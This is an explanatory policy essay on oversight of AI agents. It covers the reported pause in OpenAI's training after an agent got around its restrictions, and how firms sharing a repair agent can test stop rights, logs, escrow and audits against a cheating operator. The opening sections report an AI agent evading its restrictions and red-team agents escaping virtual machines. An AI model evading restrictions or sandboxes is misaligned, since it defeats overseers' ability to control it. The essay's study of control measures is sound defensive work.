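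The September pause was broader. OpenAI stopped the run in which the agent had got around its restrictions, then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. (Inference means running a model that already exists.) According to Business Standard, OpenAI had to confirm that the gap was closed and do more red-teaming, meaning simulated attacks on its own system, before ending the pause. OpenAI also said it wouldn't resume training the model involved.

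It isn't clear when OpenAI's pause in training began. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI ties the pause to 20 September, the day of the incident. In its earlier report, OpenAI says it stopped the affected run and "subsequently" decided on the wider pause, which it announced around 25 September. Training resumed on 1 October. The pause may therefore have lasted 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports, or perhaps closer to six for most of the models. The reason for the pause was also easy to get wrong, and KQED's headline, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, connects it to a different set of incidents.

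The scope of the pause is also hard to check because safety tests can involve the kind of work that was paused. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents, powered by its models with the strongest hacking skills, try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws and ways to escape from virtual machines, the simulated computers that isolate an agent from the real one. This work was useful, and OpenAI had made red-teaming a condition for ending the pause, but it meant running very capable models with tools, which was one of the things OpenAI had paused. An exception for safety tests makes sense, as long as somebody other than the operator can see which runs are using it.

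OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce it until 23 October, so for 22 days anyone relying on its public statements could have believed that the pause was still in force. The announcement, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, describes the new containment in some detail, including an offline copy of the web for the models to use. OpenAI plans to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company didn't say what those improvements would be.

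Outside evaluators could confirm little of this. METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring ended before the September incident, and BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes they hadn't verified even the fixes from that test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee may oversee decisions about whether the protections are sufficient. The committee has twice asked for a model to be delayed, so its oversight could matter, but the word "may" doesn't require anyone to consult it before a restart.

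OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before the restart, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This proposal could become a stronger check. It resembles an expiring authorisation, because the run needs a fresh justification to continue, but not if OpenAI both writes and accepts the justification. If an outside evaluator had to sign each one, and the servers couldn't continue the run without the signature, OpenAI couldn't restart a run without at least one outsider knowing about it that day.

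## Testing the arrangement and preparing for a breach

The companies should test each of their rights by using it before they need it, because in a good year they would hardly use them and problems could go unnoticed. For example, B might order a stop one night and find that the emergency number belongs to an engineer who left A in March.

| Test | What passing looks like | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
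| B requests a log record chosen at random | The full entry arrives within 24 hours and matches B's receipt | Some kinds of record take much longer than others |
| The committee's investigator plants a harmless event | The event reaches B's copy of the log, and the committee hears about it within a day | The event appears only after someone asks |
| B orders a real stop | The agent halts everywhere within ten minutes and stays off | B needs A's help, or commands keep arriving from another copy |
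| B pretends to lose its share of the signing key | B gets a new share, and the old one stops working | A can replace B's share by itself |
| Another operator runs the agent for a day | The agent completes about as many test repairs as it does at A | The new operator has to phone A |

B can request a record every week and should note how long A takes to send it. If records of ordinary repairs arrive in ten minutes but records of permission changes take three days, somebody at A is probably reading the permission records before sending them.

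The planted event should bypass the ordinary checks, since a log is most likely to miss events that do. With the committee's authority, an engineer at A might edit the permissions file by hand on a Sunday night to let the agent read an empty folder, without telling the people who keep the log. As with the random checks of receipts, the test fails if A can predict it. Even if the log catches 20 out of 20 planted events, it could still be missing up to about 14% of similar events, at the usual 95% confidence level.

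The companies can give a week's notice of the first test stop, in case it damages something, and no notice of later ones. A drill might have caught the fault at OpenAI in September, when the alarm worked but the automatic shutdown didn't. During the test, C should watch its gateway for commands from the stopped agent. A should also try to restart the agent without the other companies, to confirm that it can't.

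A fast recovery from the lost key may point to a weakness, because if A's help desk can issue B a new share in five minutes, it can also issue one to A.

Moving the agent is the most expensive test, and probably the most informative. A team from B or a hosting company gets the stored weights, the code and the build instructions, and tries to run the agent without help from A. The team writes down every question it has to ask A, because each one reveals something only A has, such as a password or an engineer who remembers why a setting has to be 40.

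Someone other than A should choose the test dates. If A fails a test once, it should only have to repair the fault, because a further penalty would give its engineers a reason to hide faults. A second failure of the same test should count as a breach.

If A passes all five, B and C know that A can obey and that they could manage without it. They still don't know whether A would obey when it had a lot to gain by refusing, because A gives up almost nothing by obeying in a drill.

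### Why A would keep its word

Suppose A would gain G by breaking the agreement, the others would detect the breach with probability p, and A would then lose L. If A cares only about its expected profit and keeps the gain even when caught, it complies when

G < p × L

The table shows the largest gain that B and C can deter.

| Chance of detection | Loss of 100 | Loss of 20 | No loss |
|---|---|---|---|
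| 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 18 | 0 |

When A has nothing to lose, better logs do not deter it, because it would break the agreement for any gain even if B and C had a perfect record of the breach. Excellent detection with a loss of 20 deters A less than poor detection with a loss of 100.

A also has to believe that B and C would impose the loss. Suppose B would lose 30 by leaving A and 10 by putting up with the breach. B will complain but stay, and A can predict this. If A thinks there is only a 30% chance that the others will act on a breach they detect, then a 90% chance of detection and a loss of 100 deter breaches that gain A up to 27, not 90. Moving the agent to another operator as a test therefore has a second benefit, because it reduces the loss from leaving and makes the threat to leave more credible.

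The gain from a breach may grow while the others decide what to do. Say A secretly trains its own repair agent on the faults that the shared agent finds in B's and C's code, gaining 2 a day. If the probability of detection is 0.9 and the loss L is 100, the threat deters A only if the others would respond within 45 days. Suppose that after 60 days A's own agent is so good that A no longer needs B's and C's fees or code. B and C then have nothing to take away, so L is zero.

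### Power-sharing in dictatorships

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in dictatorships, where a ruler promises his allies a share of power and can later take it back. Boix and Svolik (2013), in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*, argue that parties, legislatures and advisory councils help allies monitor the ruler, which secrecy otherwise makes hard. But power-sharing succeeds only if the allies can credibly threaten to rebel. In the condition above, a council raises p and a possible rebellion supplies L.

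Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, count a deal as sharing power only if it shifts enough power that breaking it would hurt the ruler. Saudi citizens who get well-paid public jobs in return for staying out of political organisations receive a share of the wealth, but no means of defending it. B and C would be in much the same position if A gave them free repairs and a monthly report.

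The allies can punish a ruler by leaving or moving their wealth, as well as by revolting. In medieval Europe, traders could easily hide mobile wealth from the state, and many monarchs granted towns charters and seats in parliament in return for taxes on trade. B's equivalent of mobile wealth is its fees and its code. Another of the survey's examples closely resembles an expiring authorisation. After 1688, England's Parliament passed one-year budgets that did not renew automatically, so the Crown had to keep coming back for money.

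Such a threat can weaken over time. Rebels who give up their weapons under a peace settlement lose bargaining power, and the government can then break its promises. B would similarly lose some bargaining power if it dismissed the programmers who used to repair its code by hand.

A ruler can also sabotage a deal while carrying it out. In a model by Powell that Meng and colleagues describe, the other side refuses the deal if such sabotage is likely enough to succeed. A would build most of the systems for sharing control of the agent, so B and C should have their keys and their copy of the weights before they start to depend on the agent.

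Seats on a committee are not enough either. *Accessing the State* (Meng) argues that institutions constrain a leader only when they give other elites access to the state, and so to power and resources. *Ruling the Ruling Coalition* (Luo and Rozenas, 2023) analyses how a ruler bound by a power-sharing deal can still manage what his coalition knows. Similarly, A could obey every vote and still decide who hears about a problem first.

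A ruler who gives his allies the means to punish him for breaking a deal takes a risk, because they could use the same weapons in a coup. Similarly, if B had a complete working copy of the agent, it could use the copy to hold A to the agreement or to start a rival service. The companies can reduce this risk by locking the copy, like the log, so that any two of them can open it together but none can open it alone.

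The comparison is weak in several places. A dictator's allies usually have no independent authority to enforce their agreements, whereas A, B and C have courts and are unlikely to use violence against each other. The theory better fits states that agree on limits for the AI systems each runs at home. Meng and colleagues also say it is very difficult to tell whether a stable deal rests on fear or on habit, because nobody has to carry out the punishment when a deal is stable. Finally, dictators have always needed other people's work, but an operator whose AI does that work may not, as in Forethought's coup scenarios. The others' threat to leave would then no longer deter the operator.

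The theory also gives a reason not to trust deterrence completely. A ruler may refuse to share power even when sharing would keep him safe, because he prefers a few very profitable years to a long, constrained reign. If A's managers expect to sell the company in six months, a loss a year away will hardly influence them.

### Replacing the operator

B and C should ask of every remedy whether it would take effect within the 60 days.

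If companies B and C have already tested the move to a second operator, they might switch within a week of discovering the breach. Without a test, the move could take months. After the switch, A would lose their fees, and its secret agent would stop learning from their code. The second operator has to be in a separate trust domain from A.

Escrow gives the second operator something to run. A deposits the weights, the source code and the build instructions with an independent holder, who releases them when certain conditions are met. If the holder has to wait for A's consent or a final court judgment, B and C may get the files long after the 60 days, so a signed request from both of them should be enough. A should also make a new deposit with every version, because a two-year-old copy of the agent would be a poor replacement, and the holder should check each deposit's hash against the one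 the companies approved. Escrow lets B and C carry on without A, but A still has its own copy.

A step-in right would let B and C temporarily take over running the service from A. If the service runs on A's own servers, this right has the same weakness as Tuesday's vote, since A's engineers would have to hand over the passwords. It works better if A's cloud provider also signs the agreement and promises to transfer the account on a joint order from B and C.

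An exit right lets a customer leave in an orderly way. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, is a useful model. When an outside technology supplier supports one of a firm's critical or important functions, the firm must have an exit plan and test it. The contract must require the supplier to keep the service going during a transition period while the firm moves, and must give the firm broad rights to inspect the supplier, including a right to copy relevant documents on site. DORA doesn't require a step-in right, and it wouldn't cover the repair agent unless, for example, B were a bank.

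A transition period is good protection against a supplier that goes bankrupt or gets steadily worse. It is less useful against a supplier that is cheating, because A would still be running the agent and learning from B's code during the transition. B and C should therefore be free to end the transition at any time.

### Courts and deposits

A court can sometimes take only days to order a company to stop doing something, but B would need evidence to get the order, and it would work only if A obeyed. Compensation usually takes much longer, as it did for the plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

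The companies could speed this up by having A put, say, $2 million into a bank account that neither side controls. If the referee found a serious breach, the bank would pay B and C within ten days. A could sue to get the money back, but B and C wouldn't have to wait for the court. The sum should be a reasonable estimate of the damage, because courts in many places won't enforce an amount that looks like a punishment.

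### Staff who report a breach

An engineer at A may notice the secret training run in its first week. That makes detection much more likely if the engineer dares to tell someone.

California's law SB 53 has protected some of these people since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) credited the law with recognising that AI workers need a secure way to report concerns. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can issue a temporary order while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order.

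But the California Legislature gave these protections only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The report must concern a violation of the law or a danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in a similar role who has the power to investigate. The law doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR among these recipients. That could matter in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's October dismissals, although California's general whistleblower law might still help.

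Illinois will have similar protections from January 2027. Large developers there will also need an anonymous reporting process, with monthly updates to the person who reported. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California lets covered employees sue over retaliation themselves, while the Illinois act creates no private right to sue. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

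These laws apply to companies that train very large models. They probably wouldn't help A's engineer, since A only runs a repair agent and skipping a vote is not a catastrophe. The engineer would then have to rely on the contract's protection for staff who talk to the committee or its evaluator, which should also cover reports made directly to B and C.

### Audit laws

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the first US law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. A developer qualifies if it trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

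The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. However, the developer can make the auditor read them on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. DORA, by contrast, gives customers a right to copies.

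The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on risk management and public reports, including whether it has followed the safety framework it writes for itself. If the developer doesn't commit in that framework to testing the off switch, the auditor has no obvious reason to ask for a test. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state, which is entitled only to a redacted version even if it requests access.

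The fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is small for companies of this size. A developer with revenue of $500 million a year takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. Even if detection were certain, a $1 million fine would deter only violations worth less than that to the developer. Bad publicity or the loss of a large customer could easily cost more. Only the attorney general can sue for the fines, so a business partner in B's position can't use the act directly.

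Illinois and New York require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and California within 15 days (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). All of these deadlines fit well within the 60 days. But in Illinois the deadline starts to run only when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the warning signs that OpenAI's staff dismissed before the Hugging Face attack might never have triggered it. Illinois also defines an incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model counts only if it evades the developer's controls outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

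California has taken a voluntary approach. SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026 according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), sets up independent organisations to assess AI systems. Senator McNerney's office says it takes effect on 1 January. CIO Dive reports that the governor signed it together with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Before the bill passed, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the new organisations as effectively "super-auditors", able to assess whether a system goes beyond the legal minimum. An operator with something to hide can choose not to be assessed, but its customers could refuse to buy from operators without an assessment, and B and C could make one a condition of renewing A's contract.

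An annual audit would be too slow for B and C. An auditor who visits A on one random day a year has about a 16% chance of arriving during the 60 days in which A is training its own agent. Visiting on four random days raises the chance to about 51%. If the auditor visited once each calendar month, on a day A can't predict, at least one visit would almost certainly fall within the 60 days, though perhaps too late for B and C to move the agent.
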